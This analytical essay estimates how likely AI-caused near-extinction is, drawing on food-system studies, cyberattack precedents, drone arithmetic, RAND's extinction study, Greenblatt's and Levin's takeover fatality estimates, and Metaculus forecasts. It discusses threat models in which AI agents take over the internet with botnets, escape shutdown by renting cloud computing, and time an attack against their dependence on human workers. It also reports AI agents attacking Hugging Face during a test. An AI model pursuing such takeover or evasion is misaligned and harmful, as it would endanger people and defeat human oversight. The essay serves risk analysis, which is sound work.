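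Even after these losses, there would be enough food for far more people than would survive a near-extinction. Emily Cassidy and colleagues estimated in 2013 that people directly eat about 55% of the calories in the world's crops and get about another 4% as meat, milk and eggs. Most of the rest is lost in feeding animals or goes into fuel. If yields fell by 48% and people ate all the remaining crops, they would have 52% of today's crop calories, or nearly nine-tenths of what they get now. With a 60% loss, they would have about two-thirds of their current calories.

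This is the best case, because it assumes that people share the food evenly and stop feeding grain to animals. *Cost-Effectiveness of Interventions for Alternate Food to Address Agricultural Catastrophes Globally* (Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues, 2016) estimated that a 10% loss of agricultural output could kill about 500 million people, presumably because the poorest could no longer afford to eat. If deaths rose in proportion, a 48% loss would kill 2.4 billion. That would be a global catastrophe several times over, but near-extinction requires 7.8 billion deaths.

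In the same year, Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) concluded in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* that food production methods that don't need industry could feed everyone on Earth several times over. David Denkenberger co-wrote both papers, and they don't contradict each other, because the first describes what could happen if nobody prepared, while the second describes what people could achieve if they used these methods on a large enough scale.

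Transport is the weak point in all these estimates. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that some transport keeps working, so that farmers get supplies and food still reaches people who don't farm. Without it, a good harvest could rot a few hundred kilometres from a starving city. The risk of near-extinction from an infrastructure attack therefore depends much more on whether people can transport food than on how much they grow.

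### How long, and in how many places

An outage of a few days kills few people. To cause mass famine, an outage would have to outlast the food stocks, which would take most of a year, and probably continue into a second year, when farms run out of fuel. Blouin and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for the United States. They predicted that a cyberattack on the grid would seriously disrupt the food supply, but that fair distribution might prevent famine. They found that widespread famine became a danger if recovery took a year, as it might if the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion damaged electrical equipment.

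The length of the outage depends largely on whether equipment survives. Engineers can reinstall software in days or weeks, but large power transformers are often custom-made and currently take 12 to 24 months to produce. They would take longer if the factories that make them had no electricity and many countries were ordering replacements at once.

The failure would also have to reach almost everybody. Near-extinction leaves at most 410 million people alive. India has more than 1.4 billion people, so if 30% of them survived, the event would not be near-extinction, even if everyone elsewhere died. The same is true of China and of Africa as a whole.

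Many people depend very little on the systems such an attack would disable. The World Bank and its partner agencies estimated that 666 million people had no electricity in 2023. They would suffer from the loss of imported food and medicine, but a blackout wouldn't cut off their water or light. If two-thirds of them survived, they alone would exceed the limit. The United Nations' 2025 figures, which define cities and towns broadly, put 19% of humanity in rural areas, so about 1.6 billion people would remain even if everyone in cities and towns died.

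Separate power grids don't usually fail together, since they have different owners and equipment. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that failures may become correlated if essential institutions come to depend on the same AI models or infrastructure. Two countries with unconnected grids could lose power on the same day if both had handed control to the same faulty AI.

### Past blackouts and cyberattacks

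So far, people have restored failed power and computer systems long before anybody starved. In July 2012, a blackout in India affected about 620 million people, and most had power again within a day. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within about six hours by switching the equipment back on by hand.

Companies have also kept operating without computers. In 2017, malicious software called NotPetya disabled computers at the shipping company Maersk. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, later said that staff had reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers in ten days. They ran the business by hand in the meantime, and the volume of cargo fell by only 20%.

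In 2024, a faulty update from a cybersecurity firm grounded flights and disrupted hospitals around the world. Ortutay (2026), in *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, cites the outage as evidence that the world depends heavily on a few suppliers. The firm had about 97% of the affected systems running again within a week, which also shows how quickly people can recover.

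Puerto Rico had a much longer outage after Hurricane Maria in 2017, and less than 20% of the island's electricity was back after one month. Researchers at George Washington University estimated about 3,000 excess deaths over the following months, or 0.09% of the population. Near-extinction would require a death rate about a thousand times as high.

These cases probably make recovery look easier than it would be after a deliberate global attack. Puerto Rico received food and engineers from the mainland, but after a worldwide failure nobody could send help. An AI might also come back to undo the repairs, which a storm doesn't do. Manual operation may become harder. Turchin and Denkenberger argue that industries which could once run without computers are coming to depend on them completely, and that nuclear plants and dams become dangerous without intensive maintenance. ALLFED, which studies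 substitutes for lost systems, describes research on using modified cars as local generators that run on gas made from wood.

### Self-spreading AI malware

A computer failure could reach most of the world at once only if something spread it. Turchin and Denkenberger suggest a virus containing a narrow AI. The AI would need only enough skill to adapt the virus to many kinds of hardware and trick people into installing it. They think this possibility has received too little attention, and that it becomes more dangerous the longer superintelligence is delayed, because more and more machines will be able to hurt people.

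Turchin and Denkenberger go through the systems such a virus could affect, including military robots, civilian infrastructure and laboratory equipment. They conclude that a virus affecting only one of these domains would not cause an extinction-level catastrophe. They think an attack could end civilization or cause extinction if somebody designed it to do as much damage as possible, and if either one virus reached almost all computerized systems or many viruses appeared together.

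This conclusion depends heavily on how quickly the threat emerges. If AI viruses improve gradually, security companies can prepare and people can switch off the most vulnerable systems. A sudden breakthrough or a synchronized attack would leave no time for either. Switching systems off is disruptive, since a water company that disconnects its computers has to run its pumps some other way, but it leaves the equipment intact and ready to restart.

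Turchin and Denkenberger compare civilization to a multicellular organism, which can die down to the last cell after a very small intervention. The comparison fits a modern city, which can't survive long without the systems around it. It fits humanity as a whole poorly, because a farming village can keep going after the internet fails, while a cell from a human body dies soon after the body does.

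Parts of the idea are already technically feasible. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers at the firm Calif used AI models to help build a program that could take over accounts on WeChat, a Chinese messaging service, and spread automatically to the victims' contacts. Researchers rather than criminals built the program, and it affected only one service, so it is a long way from a virus that could disable most of the world's computers.

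### Amodei's warning and the replies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of infected computers under one controller. His warning drew on a security incident in July, when about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test, according to *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026).

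Amodei described what a swarm with similar misalignment but greater capabilities could do, without predicting that one would do it. The period in question runs from March to September 2027, so nobody can yet check whether AI will have those capabilities by then.

Amodei also gives the damage from such a botnet in dollars, and he does not forecast mass death from it. He mentions hundreds of billions of dollars, which is less than 1% of the world's annual economic output, and adds that the damage could grow as AI becomes more powerful. Even at that figure, it would be the most expensive cyberattack in history.

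Security experts disagreed about whether it could happen. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told Sabin that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible and very expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel, another security company, called a malicious swarm "far-fetched" and complained that such predictions leave out the steps that would make the idea a reality. Sabin also notes that the OpenAI agents were tested with their safety classifiers turned off.

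Others thought a swarm could do great harm without controlling everything. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel said that agents could have a global effect by compromising only a few widely used software suppliers, and that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars of damage. This seems right, given the damage a single faulty update did in 2024. Near-extinction would require only the failure of the systems that supply most of the world's people, not control of the entire internet.

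Several critics pointed to the cost of computing. An ordinary botnet costs almost nothing to run because it uses its victims' machines, but AI agents need powerful chips. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, argued that this puts a "leash" on the agents. Companies can monitor and cut off agents that use a commercial model, and anyone running an open model has to pay for the computing. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Ortutay that the best current models need massive data centres, and that few places in the world could host them.

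Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of technology, was less reassured. Ortutay reports that he thinks an AI could rent computing from a cloud company, or use it without the owner noticing, and that its developer could then no longer switch it off. An AI also doesn't have to run on every computer it controls, so Thickstun's objection limits how many places it could hide but not how many machines it could damage.

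Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, expects people to fight back with AIs of comparable power, and worries more about humans using AI to hurt one another. But this help would reach some places long before others. Ortutay reports that hospitals and water plants can take years to install fixes and build defences that a company like Google could put in place much sooner.

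Amodei's commercial position also drew criticism. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. This is a reason to be wary of Amodei's proposed remedy, but it doesn't show that the forecast is wrong.

Taking over the internet would be only an early step towards near-extinction. The controller would then have to use its access to cause damage, although a persistent botnet survives only while the infected computers have power. That damage would have to reach physical equipment on most continents and last for more than a year. Amodei gives no argument for any of these later steps, and the experts who replied mostly discussed whether the takeover was possible.

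### Drones and robots

An AI could also attack people directly with machines. Amodei explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that a powerful AI would not need a body to do this, because it could control existing tools and robots through a computer. He also imagines a swarm of "millions or billions of fully automated armed drones" in a passage of the essay about authoritarian states, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026). The difference between millions and billions matters here because a few million drones would be far too few to cause near-extinction.

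If each drone could kill one person and half of them succeeded, killing 7.8 billion people would take about 15.6 billion drones. In 2024, Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said the country could make 4 million drones a year. At that rate, building them would take 3,900 years. The world makes roughly 1.2 billion smartphones a year, and factories making drones at that rate would need 13 years. If each machine could kill 100 people before it broke down or was destroyed, the attacker would need 78 million of them, or about 20 years of production at Ukraine's rate.

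Electricity is not the obstacle, because charging all 15.6 billion small drones once would use about as much as the world generates in half an hour, assuming each drone takes 0.1 kilowatt-hours.

Finding people who had scattered would be a separate task. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre estimated in 2008 that 95% of people lived on a tenth of the world's land. An attacker could start there, but survivors would leave for emptier places, and the attacker would have to search those too. The table below is based on guesses: a drone can search 10 square kilometres an hour, flies six hours a day, uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours per hour of flight and wears out after 500 hours, and each charging site serves the area within 10 kilometres.

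| To search the area once a day | The most populated tenth of the land | All habitable land |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 15 million km² | 104 million km² |
| Drones in service | 250,000 | 1.7 million |
| Replacement drones per year | 1.1 million | 7.6 million |
| Charging sites | 48,000 | 330,000 |
| Average power | 13 megawatts | 87 megawatts |

Ukraine's factories could supply enough drones to search the most populated land, and one small power station could produce enough electricity for either search. But the drones would miss anybody indoors, underground or beneath thick forest, and the attacker would still need other machines to kill the people they found.

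Upkeep would be much harder than supplying the energy. Somebody would have to deliver electricity and spare parts to hundreds of thousands of sites, many far from a working road, and defend the sites against people with strong reasons to destroy them. The factories would also have to keep running, along with the mines and chip plants that supply them. The AI would be killing the people who do most of this work today.

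An AI could take over existing machines instead of building its own, but most are useless for hunting people. The International Federation of Robotics counts more than 4 million industrial robots at work, mostly fixed to factory floors. Turchin and Denkenberger think an attack that took control of billions of sophisticated, highly autonomous robots could cause extinction. Far fewer exist today, but the danger would grow if capable robots running similar software became common in homes and on streets.

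Turchin and Denkenberger expect small killer drones to destabilise the world in the nearer future rather than cause a catastrophe by themselves. Countries could race to build swarms and stumble into a war, and an attacker could use drones anonymously to make one state blame another. Advanced air defences would limit the direct danger from drones. Between nuclear-armed states, the greatest danger might be that drones start a nuclear war, which could kill far more people than the drones could.

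## What would leave some people alive

An attack ends in near-extinction only if it kills at least 7.8 billion people and then stops before killing everyone. It might stop because the remaining people are too scattered to reach, because humans or other AIs defeat the attacker, because the AI wrecks the industry it runs on, or because it chooses to spare some people. None of these guarantees near-extinction. An early defeat could save billions of people, and the AI's collapse would save few if the AI had already released a disease that kept spreading.

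### Trying to kill everyone on paper

RAND's 2025 study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, looked for ways an AI could kill everyone. Michael Vermeer writes in Scientific American that the team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. The team then tried to disprove this hypothesis. They considered only whether an AI could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they did not count the collapse of society as extinction.

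This design makes the study more useful for working out what might save the last survivors than for estimating how many there would be.

The team considered nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the planet. It found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons, but could not rule out extinction by a pandemic. Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move as far as the poles to escape it. But factories can make much stronger greenhouse gases, which stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic people produce every year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes the report as calling this "a true extinction threat" that might disprove the hypothesis,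 although RAND found it unclear how AI would play a key part in it.

Heat would reach people wherever they lived, so being spread out would protect them less than in a war or a pandemic. If governments found the factories and closed them partway through, people might still survive near the poles, and the result would be a slow near-extinction. But an immature AI is unlikely to get that far, because it would have to hide a chemical industry roughly the size of the plastics industry.

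Dispersal helps more if groups survive or die independently of one another. Suppose, using invented numbers, that humanity consisted of 1,000 equal groups and that an attack had a 99% chance of wiping out each one independently. The chance of killing everyone would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. On average, ten groups totalling 82 million people would survive, so the usual result would be near-extinction. To have an even chance of killing everyone, the attacker would need a 99.93% chance of wiping out each group.

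Real groups' chances of survival would not be independent. A disease that got through one country's quarantine would probably get through others, and an attacker could combine methods. In an example from RAND, quoted by The Sociable, a pathogen would not have to remain more than 99% lethal if the attacker also launched nuclear weapons at the surviving population centres. The more the groups' fates depend on a common cause, the more likely it is that either nearly everyone survives or nobody does.

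The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* (2025) objects that RAND's team considered only three methods and overlooked an easier order of events. An AI could take control first, which might require few deaths, and kill everyone later by any method it chose. The Observatory cites the Netherlands, a country of 9 million, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. This is a good objection to RAND's doubts about extinction, but it matters less for an immature AI, which never gains control and would have to find the last survivors while they could still hide and fight back.

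### What an immature AI lacks

In RAND's view, an AI that lacked any one of its four requirements for extinction would fail. An immature AI lacks at least one.

| What extinction requires | Whether an immature AI would have it |
|---|---|
| The aim of causing extinction | Possibly, but most attackers would want something less |
| Control of key physical systems, such as missile launchers or chemical plants | In part, by breaking into computers or using people's access |
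| The ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection | In part, and perhaps not for long enough |
| The ability to survive and operate without human maintainers | No |

The last answer follows from the definition of an immature AI, but the two partial answers are less certain. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. AI would first have to become much better at planning far ahead on its own, escaping human supervision, concealing what it does, reaching real-world systems and surviving attempts to switch it off. Axios adds that AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously, so some of these abilities may be developing.

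An AI could also gain physical control suddenly. In a separate paper on robots, RAND warns that a software update may be enough to put millions of them in the service of a hostile AI. An AI that gained this control while it still needed people would be especially relevant to near-extinction, because it could kill on a large scale but could not keep running for long afterwards.

### The people an AI depends on

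RAND imagined an AI spraying a virus from drones. Once enough people had died, the infrastructure the AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down", because people still do nearly all the work of running it.

This dependence would end once an AI population became what Ajeya Cotra of METR calls self-sufficient, meaning that it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would have to operate robots that maintained the power supply, mined quartz, turned it into silicon wafers, etched chips and built more robots. Cotra points out that AIs that killed everyone before reaching this stage would also be destroying themselves. She thinks today's AIs clearly haven't reached it.

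In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he sees a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Their main disagreement is about robots. Lee argues that humanoid robots lack the dexterity of human hands and break down too often, and that going from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap, durable machines would take 10 to 20 years. He also doubts that AIs would have all the knowledge they needed. He says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with the machines and textbooks still there. Cotra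 replies that companies have strong reasons to train AIs on this kind of work, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by trial and error. She thinks robots are limited more by their brains than by their bodies.

Cotra guesses that sustaining the current AI population takes tens of millions of people. That is far fewer than the 410 million who could be alive after a near-extinction, so an AI could in principle kill 95% of humanity and keep its whole workforce. But it would have to choose who lived, because if it needed 50 million particular workers and a pandemic killed 95% of people at random, only 2.5 million of those workers would survive. A power station with a staff of 100 would have about five left. The AI would probably lose its power supply even with hundreds of millions of people still alive.

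Automation would reduce the number of people an AI had to keep alive. Cotra thinks it matters a lot for takeover whether an AI needs a million people or a thousand, because a thousand could all be coerced workers or willing defectors. Lee agrees that AI might direct unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces long before robots could replace them, but he thinks this would still take far more than thousands of people, because mines, forests and cables are spread across the world.

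An AI could attack before every replacement was ready. A comment on *AI alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the AI would only need to be confident that it could build chip factories later. Even refuelling power stations could wait if everything except the data centres stopped using electricity. The AI would weigh the risk of failing to rebuild in time against the risk of people shutting it down or launching a rival. This trade-off makes a premature attack more tempting, and an AI that misjudged how long its equipment would last could kill most of humanity and then stop working.

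If the AI stopped working, survivors would be safe only from attacks that it had to keep directing. Drones without a controller or a charging site would stop hunting people, but a contagious disease would keep spreading, and people would keep starving after a nuclear war.

### Defeating the attacker

Humans might also stop the attack. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, argues that even a superhuman AI could fail to overthrow humanity, because intelligence is not the same as power. Billions of people and billions of other capable AI agents might want to prevent any one agent from taking over. Cheap language models could also check an AI's memories, outputs and emails for signs of malice. Kraus thinks new weapons, such as microscopic self-replicating factories, might be especially hard for an only moderately superhuman AI to develop.

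The defending AIs might not be reliable. According to Kraus, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reply that people don't know how to steer any of these systems well enough to keep them on humanity's side. The AIs might cooperate with one another and leave people out. Kraus answers that alignment may be easier than Yudkowsky and Soares think, and might not have to be perfect to prevent widespread collusion.

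For near-extinction, the AI would have to be defeated very late, and how late depends on how the killing proceeds. If an attack killed a steady 410 million people a month, it would kill 95% of people in 19 months and everyone in 20, so only a defeat in the final month would result in near-extinction. But survivors may become harder to find as their numbers fall. If the attack instead killed half of the remaining people each month, it would pass 95% in the fifth month, and more than 5,000 people would still be alive after 20 months. A defeat at any time in between would result in near-extinction.

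The second pattern seems more realistic for an attacker that has to hunt people down, because it would reach the easiest targets first. But at most one-twentieth of humanity would then be left to defeat it, probably without working factories or armies. The killing seems more likely to stop because the attacker breaks down than because the survivors defeat it militarily.

### Whether an AI would spare anyone

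Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would leave no survivors. Kraus quotes the central claim of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if anybody builds one with anything like current techniques, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". Soares's reason, which he gave on the podcast Clearer Thinking, is that people tend to die as a side effect when an AI doesn't care about them.

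One argument that some people would survive is that a superintelligence could spare humanity while giving up almost nothing. Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that a smaller sacrifice is not in itself a reason to make it. An AI that captured the Sun's light would give up about 4.5 ten-billionths of it by leaving Earth its share. Yudkowsky compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion fortune, and expects Arnault to refuse.

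The AI would therefore need some motive for sparing people, however slight. *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly 'nice'?* describes a long dispute in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that AIs will quite plausibly be at least somewhat nice, much as humans are somewhat nice to animals. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares respond in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI would have to care in precisely the right way. An AI that cared a little might alter people to suit its own tastes, or digitise their brains and leave them in a simulation. It might also grant every wish until somebody wished for humanity's destruction.

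Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. Some would leave people alive, perhaps in a small habitat, and so would be near-extinction by headcount if most of humanity had died. The dispute about whether an AI would be nice to humans is partly about whether the survivors would have lives worth wanting, which can't be determined from the number of deaths.

An immature AI could not capture the Sun's light, and it would have more practical reasons to spare people. The Spectator reports that even Yudkowsky and Soares think a new superintelligence would probably need humans at first. A weaker AI would need them for longer, but it would have no reason to protect anyone whose work it didn't need. A human attacker might also want a chosen group to survive, as some apocalyptic groups have.

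### Greenblatt's estimate for a successful takeover

Ryan Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that a completely indifferent AI with total power would end up killing everyone, but he thinks complete indifference is unlikely. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that if misaligned AIs take over, there is about a 25% chance of extinction, and about 50% of people die on average across all the ways a takeover might go. Half of humanity is therefore not necessarily the most likely death toll. He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative.

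"Death" also has a broad meaning in the estimate. It includes changing people against their will into something they would consider as bad as death, and digitising people who would object to it on reflection. Extinction means that the takeover causes everyone's death, in this sense, within 300 years.

Greenblatt considers three causes of death.

| Cause | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
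| The AIs' industry makes Earth uninhabitable | 25% chance that a high share of people die | 15% |
| The AIs want to kill people or change them drastically | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
| Killing people helps the AIs take or keep power | 25% of people on average, unless industry causes extinction | 5% |

The industrial figure depends mainly on the AIs' motives. Greenblatt thinks keeping people alive would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He gives an 85% chance that AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because somebody else, such as an alien civilization, would compensate them. He starts with a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, for example because the AIs were impatient or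 competing with one another, then lowers it to 15% because the motive might be much stronger. The chance that the AIs have a motive and that it is enough is then 85% × 85%, or about 72%, which leaves 28%. He lowers this to about 25% because some AIs might not want to expand quickly at all.

A reader who commented on the Redwood post gave at most a 10–15% chance that AIs would care even a little. Replacing Greenblatt's 85% with 15% gives about an 87% chance that industrial expansion would kill a high share of people. This one number can account for almost all of the disagreement between Greenblatt and people who expect extinction, and no experiment measures it.

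The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. (Treating the causes as independent gives 22%.) In the other 75% of cases, he estimates that 35% of people die on average, so the total is

25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Combining the estimates for each cause also gives roughly 35%. Excluding cases of extinction, industry would kill about 16% of people on average and the takeover about 21%. If deliberate killing added 3%, and the three causes were independent, about 36% of people would die.

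Greenblatt gives no separate figure for near-extinction. In 10% of his cases, industrial expansion kills a large share of people without causing extinction. These cases add about 7 percentage points to the expected deaths, which implies that they kill an average of 70% of people. That would leave about 2.5 billion survivors, so only some of these cases could be near-extinctions.

In the comments on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Greenblatt later raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion kills most people to perhaps 35%, and of the chance that it causes something like extinction to perhaps 25%. With the other figures unchanged, the total chance of extinction would be about a third.

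Greenblatt's remark about weaker AIs matters most for near-extinction. He thinks they would probably kill a higher share of people in a takeover than more powerful AIs would, because they would be less confident of winning while their opponents were alive. He adds that failed attempts could kill many people, and that having many rogue AIs makes it more likely that one would benefit from mass death, for example through a pandemic. A very powerful AI could safely leave people alone, at least until its industry got in their way.

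### Is partial killing a narrow target?

John Clark Levin replied to Greenblatt in 2026 that a superintelligence would probably kill either relatively few people or everyone. He thinks people would resist desperately if an AI's industry were about to kill them, for example by boiling away the oceans, and the AI would then either lose or exterminate them to end the threat. He therefore sees few stable outcomes in which an AI kills billions but tolerates the rest.

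Levin also argues that defences tend to hold until they suddenly fail. Hospitals keep deaths low in an epidemic until they are overwhelmed, and an army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses. If armies, hospitals, power grids and factories all failed at once, people would be far more vulnerable to an engineered pandemic or to robots that build more robots.

Levin compares the possible outcomes of AI to those of airliner accidents. Most accidents kill nobody, and of those that kill anyone, roughly half kill everyone on board. Few kill an intermediate share such as 35% or 50%, because only a small range of impact speeds and angles would kill about half the passengers. Similarly, Levin thinks few combinations of an AI's abilities and aims would kill about half of humanity. He expects a superintelligence's ability to kill to grow far beyond what it would need to kill 8 billion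 people, much as nuclear arsenals grew within decades from being able to destroy one city to tens of thousands.

The airliner comparison assumes a common cause that affects everybody similarly. Passengers in one aircraft suffer the same impact, but people live in different countries, some behind closed borders and some without electricity. The Black Death in Europe and the epidemics in the Americas after 1492 were the kind of intermediate disaster that the comparison suggests is rare. However, no intelligent attacker was behind them, and an attacker that was still functioning could go after the survivors.

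Levin puts numbers on the outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance | Where near-extinction fits |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept alive without any power | 29% | The cases with survivors |
| More than 1% but less than 99% of people killed | 8% | Only the cases with at least 95% killed |
| Less than 1% killed | 63% | None |

The 29% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of extinction. If the AI kept only a million people alive, in what Levin calls "zoo-like conditions", that would be near-extinction by headcount, and the survivors would have lost control of their future. Levin doesn't say how much of the 29% comes from such cases.

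The 8% also covers more than near-extinction, ranging from 82 million deaths to more than 8 billion. If every share of deaths in that range were equally likely, outcomes in which more than 95% of people die would make up only about 4% of the 8%, a chance of about one in 300. Levin's figures therefore allow near-extinction to be very unlikely or to have a chance of more than one in four, depending on how often the AI keeps a few people alive.

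Levin's estimate of expected deaths in a takeover, about 89%, is also much higher than Greenblatt's 50%. It matches his other figures if every outcome in the 29% and the 8% involves a takeover and about half of humanity dies on average in the 8%, since (29 + 4) / 37 is about 89%. Levin's 29%, unlike Greenblatt's 25%, already accounts for the chance that no takeover happens.

### From a superintelligence to a weaker AI

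Greenblatt's numbers apply only if the AIs win, so they don't give the death toll of a failed attack. A defeated AI would never get to build its industry, which rules out industrial expansion, the cause of 15 of his 24 percentage points of extinction risk. The remaining causes are deliberate killing and killing to gain power. His remark about weaker AIs suggests they would have more reason to kill, but they would also be less able to, and he doesn't estimate which effect is larger.

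It is also doubtful that a weak AI would want to kill as many as 95% of people. In the comments on his notes, Greenblatt points out that coups are often surprisingly bloodless, and asks whether killing 90% of people would improve an AI's chances more than killing 30%. If an AI could build up power gradually, killing people early might only provoke a stronger response. Other commenters object that an AI, unlike a coup leader, doesn't need people to rule over. They argue that an AI only slightly smarter than humanity would be most vulnerable to missiles, sabotage and rival AIs, and so would have the most reason to release a killer virus once it had enough robots.

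That last condition matters, because an immature AI doesn't have enough robots. Until it did, killing nearly everyone would kill the people who maintain it as well as its opponents. A calculating AI in this position would do better to target the governments, armies and laboratories that could stop it, which would take far fewer deaths. It might still cause near-extinction if it used a weapon it couldn't limit. A pandemic released to weaken humanity by 30% could kill far more people than the AI intended.

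Levin argues that people who fight a superintelligence may provoke their own extermination. Against an immature AI, however, they have a good chance of winning, which makes a low death toll more likely. His point about sudden failure applies better here, since hospitals and supply chains can collapse however intelligent the attacker is. But their collapse wouldn't necessarily kill everyone, because hundreds of millions of people depend very little on them.

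The claim that a superintelligence would have far more killing power than it needed doesn't apply to an immature AI, which is by definition somewhere between harmless and unbeatable. Levin expects that range to be narrow. The danger from immature AIs depends on how long they stay in it. If they pass through it in a few weeks, few attacks will happen in that time. By Lee's estimate, AIs may depend on human workers for another 50 years, and some could become able to kill billions of people long before they could survive without those workers.

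Levin also expects AIs to be prone to irrationality, which applies at least as much to an immature AI. He argues that when today's models defy people, they have usually lapsed into a delusional or malicious persona instead of calculating carefully. A superintelligence in that state might kill everyone even though doing so would badly harm it. A weaker AI might try to do the same but be unable to finish, shutting down for lack of electricity while some people were still alive.

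## How likely near-extinction is: forecasts and calculations

Almost no published forecast gives a separate probability for near-extinction, and none of the main ones gives one for near-extinction caused by an immature or malicious AI. Survey questions usually cover either the death of at least 10% of people or extinction. Near-extinction lies between the two, so anyone who wants a probability for it has to work it out from answers to other questions. Forecasts on Metaculus imply about a 2% chance of near-extinction by 2100 from AI of any kind, but another calculation from the same website gives 0.6%.

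### The Ragnarök calculation

Three of the Ragnarök questions on Metaculus build on one another. The first, *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018), is about a global catastrophe from any cause. The second is whether a failure of AI would be the cause, and the third is whether an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people.

| Question | Latest forecast | Forecasters |
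|---|---|---|
| Will a global catastrophe happen by 2100? | 35% | 413 |
| If one happens, will an AI failure be the cause? | 25% | 468 |
| If AI causes one, will it kill at least 95% of people? | 30% | 309 |

The chance of all three is

35% × 25% × 30% ≈ 2.6%

The first two factors alone give a chance of nearly 9% that AI causes a global catastrophe this century.

The last factor has changed the most. It was 68% when 226 people had answered the question on Metaculus, and it fell by more than half as 83 more joined. The forecast that AI would be the cause was also higher before, at 30%. With those two older values, the product would be 7.1%.

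Forecasters also disagree widely with one another. Earlier, Tamay's question had a range of 10% to 60% around the same central forecast of 35%. Metaculus's range for AI as the cause was 10% to 66.6%. Multiplying the two low ends by the latest 30% gives 0.3%, and using the two high ends instead gives 12%. This spread overstates the disagreement, because someone with a low answer to one question may have a high answer to the other, but 2.6% is clearly not a precise estimate.

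A separate Metaculus question, answered by 43 people, allows a rough check. They gave a 10% chance that a global catastrophe from any cause would kill at least 95% of humanity. AI accounts for 7.5 of those 10 percentage points (25% × 30%), which leaves 2.5 points for all other causes. A catastrophe without AI would then have about a 3% chance of killing that many people. Direct forecasts were 7% for a biological catastrophe and 1% for a climate disaster, so the estimates are reasonably consistent.

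### Taking out extinction

The 2.6% includes cases in which everybody dies. Metaculus forecasters give a 22% chance that humanity would go extinct within 20 years of falling below 400 million people. Removing that share leaves

2.6% × 78% ≈ 2.0%

for near-extinction with survivors. The forecast of 22% is itself uncertain. It was 29% at an earlier date, when Metaculus showed a range of 8% to 50%. But anywhere in that range, the chance of near-extinction would still be between 1.3% and 2.4%.

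The bigger problem is that the 22% may not apply to AI. The question covers any cause, and after most disasters nobody is trying to kill the survivors. A capable AI might try to, which would make extinction much more likely than 22%. An immature AI that had lost its power supply would be less of a threat, so for that case 22% could be about right or too high. The two thresholds may also stop matching if the population grows. If it reached 10 billion, a 95% loss would leave 500 million people, and the question about falling below 400 million wouldn't yet apply.

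A forecast specific to AI gives a very different answer. In *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024), 76 people put the chance at 2%. Subtracting that from 2.6% leaves 0.6% for near-extinction. The two figures also imply that about three-quarters of the AI disasters that killed 95% of people would go on to kill practically everyone. This calculation uses a better-matched question, but it subtracts one small, rounded number from another, so if the 2% was really 1.5% or 2.5%, the result would be 1.1% or 0.1%.

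The 2% is also hard to reconcile with the site's most popular forecast on the subject. About 1,800 people have answered *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), and they put the chance of extinction from any cause at 1%. Both numbers could be right only if humans survived to 2100 in at least half of the cases where AI left fewer than 5,000 people alive. More likely, different people answered the two questions and disagree.

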